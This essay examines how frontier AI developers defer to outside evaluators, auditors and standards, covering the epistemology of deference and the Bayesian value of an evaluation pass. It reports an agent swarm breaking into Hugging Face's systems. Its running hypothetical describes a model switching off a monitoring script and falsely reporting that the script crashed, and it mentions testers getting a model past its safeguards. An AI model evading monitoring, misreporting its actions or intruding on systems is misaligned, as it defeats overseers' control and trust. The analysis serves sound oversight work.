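# Deference to External Standards and Expert Evaluators in AI Safety

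## What does it mean for an AI developer to defer, and to whom?

To defer is to accept someone else's judgement because it is theirs, without checking the reasons for it. A patient who takes prescribed tablets without ever having looked at a drug trial defers to the doctor. In AI safety, the question of deference arises mainly for the few companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies must decide whether each new model is safe enough to run and sell. Their own staff test the models, but they also rely on people outside the company. Regulators, customers and the public rely on those same people, usually with much less information.

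Some of these outsiders are outside evaluators: people or organisations that do not work for the developer and that test its models or examine its practices. Others write standards. A standard is a published document of requirements or methods, agreed by a recognised body, against which an inspector can check a product or a company. A handful of names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what frontier models can do and reviews developers' accounts of their own risks. It lives on donations and takes no fees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it access to models and free use of them.
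- Apollo Research announced in Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that it would audit advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, meaning goals at odds with those their developers intended.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models, often before their release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and began as the US AI Safety Institute.
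- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies that publishes standards for most industries, AI now included.
- CEN and CENELEC write European standards, CENELEC for electrical engineering and CEN for most other fields; the European Commission has asked them for standards to fill in the detail of the EU's AI Act.

### Belief and action

A developer defers in belief when its managers think a model is safe because a competent tester says so. It defers in action when it follows the tester's verdict, whatever its own staff think. A developer can easily do one without the other. It might hold back a model after an adverse verdict that its engineers consider mistaken. Or it might fully accept an adverse report and release the model anyway, because a competitor is about to release one.

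Evaluators worry more about a company that agrees with their findings and carries on as before. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Apollo had already concluded in 2023 that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. Little of that authority exists, and at the end of September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that no law yet required outside evaluations. Evaluators have instead been gaining the right to publish their findings. For example, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks and practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Publishing findings may change what people believe about a model, but a developer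 would give up much more control by letting evaluators stop its release.

### Four kinds of outside authority

Developers defer to published standards, precedents, audits and evaluations, and expert judgement. Each helps answer a different question, and a fair amount of confusion comes from mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

In 2023, ISO and its sister body for electrical engineering published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including written policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. A customer can learn from a certificate that a company has these procedures, but not how any particular model behaves. AEF-1, a newer and less formal standard, sets minimum conditions for the evaluators' own work. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model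 before release, it disclosed that AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. SecureBio had agreed to five and got four, NPR reported. Someone who knows no biology can see from those numbers that the work was rushed, but the numbers don't establish whether Astra could help somebody make a weapon.

A developer relies on **precedent** when it reasons that a new case is like an earlier one that turned out acceptable. This reasoning is only as good as the likeness between the two cases. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. Companies also borrow precedents from other industries. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defended its admission of outside evaluators by comparing them to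 the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it conceded that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, whose examiners are sent by the regulator, Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks set at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. It scored below human experts on biological research questions, but sometimes beat them when testers gave it bioinformatic tools. Testers who tried to trick it past its safeguards obtained "answers that should have been prevented". These findings apply to one model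 under particular conditions, and the results with bioinformatic tools show that different conditions can produce different findings.

An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, usually with access to non-public information. METR did something close to this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its researchers compared the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version and with internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development, Boston 25 News reported. Testing the model from outside could not have revealed this. The terms "audit" and "evaluation" have no settled boundary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring organisations as well as models, and treats an audit as evaluation combined with "verification",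 which means confirming specific claims. It also warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

**Expert judgement.** Someone still has to interpret test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. He also said it is hard to be sure that results mean much outside the test settings. His conclusion about current models therefore relies partly on his own judgement of how far the results apply. Where no test exists, or where tests conflict, a developer may have only expert judgement to defer to. But outsiders then have no procedure to inspect and can assess only the expert.

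In practice the four are hard to separate. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, as Brundage and colleagues insist, and the committee that wrote the standard drew on precedents and its members' opinions. A company that trusts an auditor's certificate may therefore be indirectly trusting a guess that a committee made some years ago.

### Why a developer would defer

The most obvious reason for a developer to defer is that it lacks expertise. A company can be very good at training language models but have few people who know what it takes to culture a pathogen, which is why SecureBio reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report. Outsiders who work with several developers have also seen failures that no single developer has seen. Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American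 institutes found safety problems that the developers fixed before release.

The argument from expertise has a limit, though, because the developer knows more than anyone else about most questions concerning its own model. Anthropic acknowledges this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where its stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. A developer's lack of expertise is therefore a good reason to defer about pathogens but a poor reason to defer on every question.

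A developer's financial interest is another reason to defer to outside evaluators, even when its own staff know more. The company loses money if it judges its model too risky to release. A judge who owns shares in the defendant steps aside for the same reason, however well she knows the law. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. Apollo Research observed in 2023 that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid slowing them down, which requires no bad faith. This argument favours outside evaluators only if they don't share the developer's interest, and METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a motive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

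Secrecy is another reason to involve outside evaluators. Some evidence about a model's risks would help attackers or competitors, so Anthropic says it cannot publish everything and instead lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. In METR's autumn review, Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work". Outsiders who accept METR's conclusions without being able to check them are deferring in the strict sense of the definition. Anthropic can see all the evidence itself, so secrecy gives it no reason to *believe* METR, but it does give the company a reason to submit to METR's scrutiny, so that others have something better to rely on than the company's own word.

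### The error that everyone shares

Organizations that defer to an authority adopt its mistakes along with its knowledge. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing would let businesses and government agencies rely on one shared assessment of a model instead of each attempting their own. This would save a great deal of work, but they would all miss whatever the auditor overlooked.

Deferring to a shared evaluator can make each developer less likely to miss a danger but make it more likely that all of them miss it. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each judge their own models, each has a one-in-five chance of missing a certain kind of danger, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead defer to a single evaluator who misses the danger one time in ten, each developer's chance of missing it is halved,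 but the chance that all five miss it rises to 1 in 10.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on how the harm happens. If a single dangerous release can cause it, the shared evaluator is far better, because the chance that at least one developer makes a mistake falls from 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) to 10%. But the shared evaluator is far worse if safety depends on somebody noticing in time to warn the rest, because it removes the dissenting company that would have noticed. The example also overstates how independent developers are, since real ones use similar methods and would tend to miss similar things even if each worked alone.

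An incident in the summer of 2026 exposed such a blind spot. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was seeking a role as an evaluator inside the laboratories. Its argument about timing still holds, because testing a finished model cannot prevent harm that happens during development.

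### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In May the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, the companies themselves came under pressure. OpenAI's disclosure prompted many similar admissions, and California later sued the company; the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

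On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face attack in an essay calling for slower development, and committed his company to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A METR team had started work inside Anthropic by mid-October. In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors, on terms that appeared much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

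Between the pledges and their fulfilment came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It is voluntary and creates no law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers, under which each company undertakes to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
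2. give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports of the internal team and the outsiders, and to see that the company remedies what they find.

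Under the accord, an outside evaluator judges whether the controls work, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. The signatories have promised to listen to the evaluator, who reports to a committee of the company's own board, and that committee decides what to do.

The companies have also kept much of the choice of whom to defer to. The accord does not set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. Nor does it define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, and Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the omission. The companies did agree to meet and "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point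 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. By November one signatory was asking for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles he wants in it.

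## When is it rational to put another's judgement in place of one's own?

A developer that lets outside evaluators test its models will eventually find that they disagree with its own staff. Suppose an engineer is reading the logs of a training run, which are automatic records of what the model did. In one log, the model switches off a monitoring script to finish a task, then reports that the script crashed. This worries the engineer, but an outside evaluator has passed the finished model after two weeks of testing. The engineer knows little about testing models for dangerous behaviour, and the evaluator has never seen the log. How confident should the engineer be that the model is dangerous?

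Philosophers have argued for some forty years about how a person should respond to an expert's verdict, usually with a doctor, a physicist or a priest as the expert. Nearly all agree that she shouldn't ignore it, but they disagree about what role her own reasons should then play.

### Refusing to think for oneself

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with how little anyone can check. He believed that relativity physics was correct, but he lacked the mathematics to read the books and articles that support it. He argued that such a belief can still be rational, because a layperson may have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for instance that she has studied the question long and systematically. On Hardwig's account, they do not strengthen the case for the claim itself.

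Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then analysed the data to isolate 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. An author who believed only what he could verify himself could not have believed the result.

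Hardwig concluded that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone she acknowledges as the expert. She may raise objections, but the expert decides whether they are any good, because only the expert fully understands the methods. She may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

On this view the engineer should send the log to the evaluator and accept the answer. Sending the log is good advice, but the evaluator may have no time to look at it. In that case nobody competent has answered the engineer's objection, and Hardwig's argument gives her no reason to drop it. It is also unclear which of the two is the layperson. The engineer knows how the training system works and what its logs normally look like, the evaluator knows how to test models, and judging whether this model is dangerous takes both kinds of knowledge.

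Hardwig allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. He observed that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to colleagues, who can test a biased expert's arguments. An engineer who knows that the evaluator hopes to keep its access to her company's models has a suspicion of this kind, but a motive to be lenient is far from proof that the evaluator was lenient.

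### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, summarises a stronger position from her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to this preemption view, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. Zagzebski took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows she is late, but she no longer counts that as a reason to drive on.

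Zagzebski holds that a person can rationally put an authority's judgement in place of their own if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves. She also accepts a second ground, that the resulting beliefs are more likely to survive the person's later reflection.

The chief argument for preemption is also Raz's, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes it at length before attacking it. To illustrate, suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the evaluator is right 90 times and the engineer 70 times, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the evaluator will be right on 27 of those and the engineer on 7. If the engineer always follows the evaluator, she is right 90 times. If she defers only partially, sticking to her own view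 in a third of the disagreements with no way of telling which third to pick, she is right only about 83 times.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green. When green comes up 75% of the time, rats learn to always choose green, and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green in about 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if the order is random (0.75² + 0.25²).

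However, Raz explicitly assumes that the person has no other relevant information, whereas the engineer has the log. Suppose such evidence lets her pick out four of the seven questions on which she is right, but also leads her to wrongly override the evaluator on two of the other 27. She is now right 92 times, better than the evaluator. Lackey argues more generally that a person would do better still by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong or when what it says is highly doubtful. Making an exception for doubtful claims works only if the person's doubts are reliable. A manager who finds every unwelcome verdict highly doubtful would do worse than one who always defers.

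Lackey also denies that always following an authority would require anyone to discard their own reasons. A person could treat the authority's judgement as evidence strong enough to outweigh those reasons every time. This is the total-evidence view, on which one weighs an authority's judgement, as strong evidence, with whatever other evidence one has.

The two views differ most clearly when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief about the pills more than his judgement of the doctor. Lackey objects that the prescription seems absurd to him only because of everything else he knows about pills, which is the evidence he was supposed to set aside. She thinks the defender of preemption is still weighing evidence but describing it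 as something else.

The engineer's position is much the same. On the preemption view, she may not weigh the log against the evaluator's pass, but she may ask whether the evaluator is an authority on *this* model. Zagzebski allows for this when she says that church members may conclude that the church is no more likely than they are to be right about one particular teaching, although doing this often would weaken their trust in the church generally. So the engineer can reach a sensible answer on either view. The problem for Zagzebski is that the log must somehow count against the evaluator's authority, and it is hard to see how it could unless the engineer weighs it.

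Arnon Keren, who largely shares Zagzebski's view, raised a different difficulty. A person who disagrees with an expert can also suspend belief, and so at least avoid believing something false. Zagzebski replies in the same article that the expert can suspend belief too, and that a person's record is still best if they believe when the expert believes and suspend belief when the expert does. This reply works if an evaluator is free to report that the tests were inconclusive. If the contract allows only "pass" or "fail", the engineer never learns of the evaluator's doubts, so she cannot suspend belief when the evaluator does.

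### Advisers who have to answer questions

Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers. Jurors hear experts from the prosecution and the defence and weigh what each has said, and nobody tells the jurors to replace their own opinion with an expert's. We also expect advisers to explain their opinions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a competent colleague, who gave her none of the test results. Lackey grants that the oncologist may *know* the diagnosis, but still thinks it wrong for her to assert it flatly as an expert, because she could not answer any questions about it. A chief executive who announces that a model is safe, having read only the evaluator's verdict, is in the same position. An evaluator who publishes only a "pass" gives the engineer nothing to compare with her log.

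Lackey quotes a good reply on behalf of preemption from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Someone who worries that her judgement is biased gains little by deliberating further, because the same bias may shape the deliberation and lead her to reject correct advice. This matters a great deal for a company with a product to sell. In the reverse of the engineer's case, the evaluator has failed the model, and a manager with a launch date has found a reason to think the result is a false alarm. On the total-evidence view he should weigh his reason against the verdict, but his employer's interest is most likely to distort his judgement when he does this. The engineer's log points against her employer's interest, so she has less cause to suspect herself of bias. It therefore seems reasonable to give staff more room to doubt a pass than to doubt a fail, although how a company should turn that into a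 release decision is a separate question.

Another disadvantage of complete deference appears only later. Lackey points out that someone who relies wholly on an authority passes up many chances to gather her own evidence, and has very little left if she ever comes to reject that authority. A developer that stopped keeping and reading its training logs because the evaluator's passes had always proved correct would have little evidence of its own if it later stopped trusting the evaluator.

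Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to people who defer to AI systems, such as a doctor using software to read a scan. He argues that the standard objections to preemption all become stronger there:

- An authority can overlook something that a non-expert knows. Users who are impressed by an AI system's record may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account.
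- Preemption can trap people in a corrupt community, because members judge the community's authorities by beliefs that they learned from those authorities. AI systems can also shape what their users see, and they rarely show the hesitation or incoherence that gives a human expert away.
- A person who gives up her own grounds for a belief may get nothing in return. Many AI systems produce an answer without any reasons that the user could adopt.

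The second objection is weaker against the engineer's evaluator, because an outside evaluator is easier to question than an AI system. The other two objections apply fully to anyone who publishes only a verdict.

Lange's alternative is a version of the total-evidence view in which the user defers by default, unless at least one of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The log satisfies the last condition. If the evaluator tested only for help with weapons or hacking, and never for evasion of monitoring, the first condition holds as well.

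These conditions make a useful checklist, but they only settle whether to defer, not how much weight to give the log, which is a question about probabilities. Lange says that an AI system's output should be one reason among others, yet under his rule the user either defers or holds back. The last condition is also very easy to meet, since an engineer can nearly always name something that an outsider did not look at.

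### The expert principle, and why it is too strict

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. *Deference Done Right* lists several things whose credences one might want to adopt, including highly rational people, objective chances and one's own future opinions. The simplest way to treat someone as an expert on a claim A is to satisfy this equation:

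P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

The left side is one's own probability for A after learning the expert's credence. If the engineer learns that the evaluator is 30% confident that the model is dangerous, she becomes 30% confident too, whatever she thought before. This is about as close as probability theory gets to the preemption view.

The equation applies only to someone who has learned x and nothing else. The engineer has also seen the log, so she needs P(A | x and the log). This equals x only if the log adds nothing to what the evaluator's credence already reflects.

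The equation also fails in a less obvious way. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that many experts are "modest", meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose, to adapt one of the paper's examples, that you think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. You know that the evaluator's credence in danger will be 90% if the model is dangerous and 20% if it is safe. If you then learn that her credence is 90%, you should be *certain* that the model is dangerous, because otherwise it would have been 20%. This violates the equation, even though her credence is closer to the truth than your initial 50% in either case and you would gladly let her decide for you.

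This difficulty arises with any modest expert, meaning one who is not certain what her own opinions are. When you suppose that she holds a particular set of opinions, you become certain that she holds them. She is not certain of this, so you cannot match her opinions exactly.

Several philosophers have proposed repairing the principle so that you adopt the opinion the expert *would* have if she learned the same fact. Dorst and colleagues show that this is much too weak. Suppose an evaluator's credence in danger is 20% when the model is dangerous and 80% when it is safe. You become certain of danger when you hear "20%", and so would she if she learned that hers was the expert's opinion. You therefore satisfy the repaired principle and count as deferring to her, even though she would lose every even-money bet on the question.

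### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues suggest testing deference by decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision at all, you would rather have it made with her credences than with your own, as though you were giving her power of attorney. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition that they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

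where E is your own estimate, meaning the average of the possible values weighted by how likely you think each one is. In words: on learning that the expert's estimate is at least so high, you make yours at least that high too. The condition asks for agreement about which side of a line a quantity falls on, and leaves the exact number open. The same paper proves that totally trusting someone about a quantity is equivalent to expecting her estimate of it to be more accurate than yours, on every reasonable way of measuring accuracy.

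The condition has to cover every quantity, because trusting the expert's confidence in claims that are either true or false is not enough. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was, but two of his co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample by computer. In it, a bet wins 29 in one situation, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in a third. The expert would accept the bet in all three situations, and you expect to lose 0.26 on average if she does, even though you trust her confidence in every claim. An evaluator could similarly be a good guide to whether a model is dangerous but a poor guide to how much damage it would do, and a release decision depends on both.

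Total trust does not mean copying the expert, either. *Local Trust*, a post that explains the paper for a wider audience, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. Before hearing from her, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. You know she is slightly overconfident, so when she says 75%, you move to 70%. If you had to choose between her credences and your current ones, you would still let her decide for you whether to take any bet on rain. But you would do better to hear her forecast, correct it to 70% and decide for yourself.

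That partly settles the disagreement between Zagzebski and Lackey. A person can prefer an expert's judgement to her own *unaided* judgement and still think that the two combined would be more accurate than either alone. Raz's argument shows how much accuracy she can lose by combining them badly. Whether the engineer should weigh the log or set it aside therefore depends on how well she can weigh it. The mathematics offers only limited reassurance, because it shows that combining is better given what she already believes, and someone with a bias she doesn't know about will also expect to gain by it.

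*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which applies the same theorem to delegating decisions to AI agents, notes that total trust across the board is rare in practice. People more often trust experts locally, relying on a forecaster about the weather but not about share prices. The engineer might let the evaluator decide everything that depends on the model's knowledge of biology, but nothing that depends on how the model behaves when monitored. How an outsider can tell who has earned even local trust is a harder question.

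### What a pass is worth

An evaluator who reports "pass" has given a verdict and no credence. To turn the verdict into one, the engineer needs a starting probability and the evaluator's error rates. Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

Suppose that 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and that the evaluator fails 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. These figures are invented, and the first error rate would be hard to learn in practice, since somebody would have to try the evaluation on models already known to be dangerous. The arithmetic is easiest to see with 1,000 models:

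| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator fails the model | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Evaluator passes the model | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.3%. Of the 125 that fail, 80 are dangerous, so a fail raises it to 64%. More than a third of the failed models are safe, even though the evaluator fails only one safe model in twenty, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

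Now suppose that the evaluator catches only 30% of dangerous models. Then 70 of them pass, along with the same 855 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 70/925, or about 7.6%, chance of being dangerous. The developer can still truthfully announce that its model passed an outside evaluation, but the pass has only lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 7.6%. Wrongly failing safe models reduces the value of a pass much less. If the evaluator again catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 20% of safe ones instead of 5%, the probability after a pass is 20/740, or about 2.7%. The number to ask about is therefore the rate of false passes, meaning how often the evaluator passes a dangerous model.

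The same calculation can include the log. Suppose 40% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones produce a log like the one the engineer saw, and the evaluator's tests had no bearing on this kind of behaviour. Of the models that passed, 8 of the 20 dangerous ones and about 86 of the 855 safe ones would have such a log. The engineer's probability should then be 8/(8 + 85.5), or about 8.6%, so the pass and the log almost cancel out. If she had let the verdict replace her own evidence, she would have stopped at 2.3%, and with the log alone she would have gone to about 31%. But if the evaluator had examined the log and the verdict already reflected everything in it, the preemption view would give the correct answer of 2.3%, because raising that figure would count the log twice.

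All of this assumes that the engineer would have heard about a fail. The public often can't assume that, because a developer that dislikes one verdict can ask for another. Suppose it tries up to three evaluators, each with the original error rates, stops as soon as one passes the model, and publishes only that pass. Suppose also that the evaluators' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if they use similar methods. A dangerous model fails all three with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so it obtains a pass 48.8% of the time. A safe model fails all three with probability 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, so practically every safe model obtains a pass. Out of 1,000 models, 48.8 dangerous ones and 899.9 safe ones end up with a published pass, so about 5.1% of the models with a published pass are dangerous (48.8/948.7). That is more than double the risk that a pass left before, even though each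 evaluator's error rates are the same.

The 5.1% is an average over very different histories. If the first evaluator passed the model, the probability of danger is 2.3%. If the first failed it and the second passed it, the probability is about 27%, and if only the third passed it, about 86%. The engineer may know which of these happened, but a customer reading the announcement doesn't, and the published report could be identical in each case. A pass is therefore weak evidence of safety for an outsider who doesn't know how often the evaluator passes dangerous models and what the developer would have published if the model had failed. Anthropic's agreement that it cannot veto METR's findings helps with the question of what would have been published, but not with how often METR passes dangerous models.

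## Which experts on AI should an outsider trust, and how accurate have they been?

Someone who hears that a model passed an outside evaluation usually can't find out how often that evaluator passes dangerous models. Deciding whom to trust is even harder when experts disagree. One AI researcher warns that the technology could kill everyone, while another with equally good degrees calls the idea absurd. A newspaper reader who can't check either researcher's reasoning can still ask which of them is more likely to know.

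The question is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates wondered how a man could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave it its modern form. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind, and Goldman thought this too pessimistic. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another:

1. the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's;
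2. agreement from other experts;
3. other experts' appraisals of the rivals, including formal credentials;
4. the rivals' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

### What the five kinds of evidence yield for AI

Much of an expert's argument consists of statements that a novice cannot check, which Goldman calls "esoteric". A novice can still notice when one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts that as some sign of greater knowledge. He puts much less weight on quickness and polish, because well-coached witnesses have those too. People argue about AI risk largely in blog posts, podcasts and open letters, so an outsider can follow more of the dispute than in most technical fields. But plain language can make an esoteric claim look easy to check. For example, very few people can judge the evidence for the claim that "the model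 behaves well only when it detects a test", even though the sentence is easy to understand.

The number of experts on one side often means less than it seems to. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing from hearing the followers as well. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence for H is the product of two fractions:

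[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, and H is false)]

The left-hand fraction measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports H, and the right-hand fraction measures how much Y's agreement adds. As an invented example, suppose X believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A novice who starts out 50% confident in H should become 80% confident on hearing X's opinion. If Y is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, the novice's confidence should rise to 94%. If Y copies X, the right-hand fraction is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that Y's agreement can add nothing even if Y doesn't always copy X. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether H is true or false, the fraction is still 1.

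AI researchers read the same papers and use the same benchmarks, and many have worked at the same few companies. A letter with a thousand signatures therefore represents far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently, for instance when two teams test the same model with different methods.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. They mean little if the experts themselves know little. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can build and study models, but weak evidence that she can predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because her examiners could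 not test that.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Many AI experts work for developers or own shares in them, so an outsider should expect a similar bias. Researchers who study catastrophic risks have an opposing interest, because they can raise money more easily if the risks seem large. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, since a second opinion from within the field will have the same bias. It makes sense to trust experts more when they speak against their own interest. For example, a developer's admission that its model misbehaved is more credible than its assurance that the model behaved, though a developer that calls its model dangerously capable may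 also be advertising it.

Goldman thought that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check these records themselves, because a statement that only an expert can assess today may become obvious to everyone later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Experts who are repeatedly right, on questions with too many possible answers for lucky guesses, must know something about the subject. They can then vouch for other experts whose records are harder to check.

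*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that novices can reliably use such evidence to reach a better justified judgement. That seems right for the long-range disputes about AI, where credentials and interests roughly cancel out and it is too early to check any predictions. But experts have also made many predictions about AI that anyone can now check.

### When does experience make an expert accurate?

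Experience makes an expert's intuition trustworthy only in some kinds of work. Daniel Kahneman built his career on showing how often intuitive judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition succeeds. After several years of trying to locate their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

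Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using signs that in some cases had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Political experts don't meet the conditions, and in Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasts, highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the complexity of large historical developments, which they think no one can forecast far ahead. They also warn that people feel just as confident when they have no skill, so an outsider can learn very little from an expert's certainty.

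Some work in AI safety meets the conditions quite well. A red-teamer, who searches for prompts that get a model past its safeguards, sees within seconds whether an attempt has worked and may make thousands of attempts in a year. People who forecast next year's test scores find out within months whether they were right, though few have made many such forecasts. Someone who predicts that a model will behave after release as it did in testing gets slow and patchy feedback, because misbehaviour can go unnoticed. Nobody has had practice predicting whether AI will cause human extinction.

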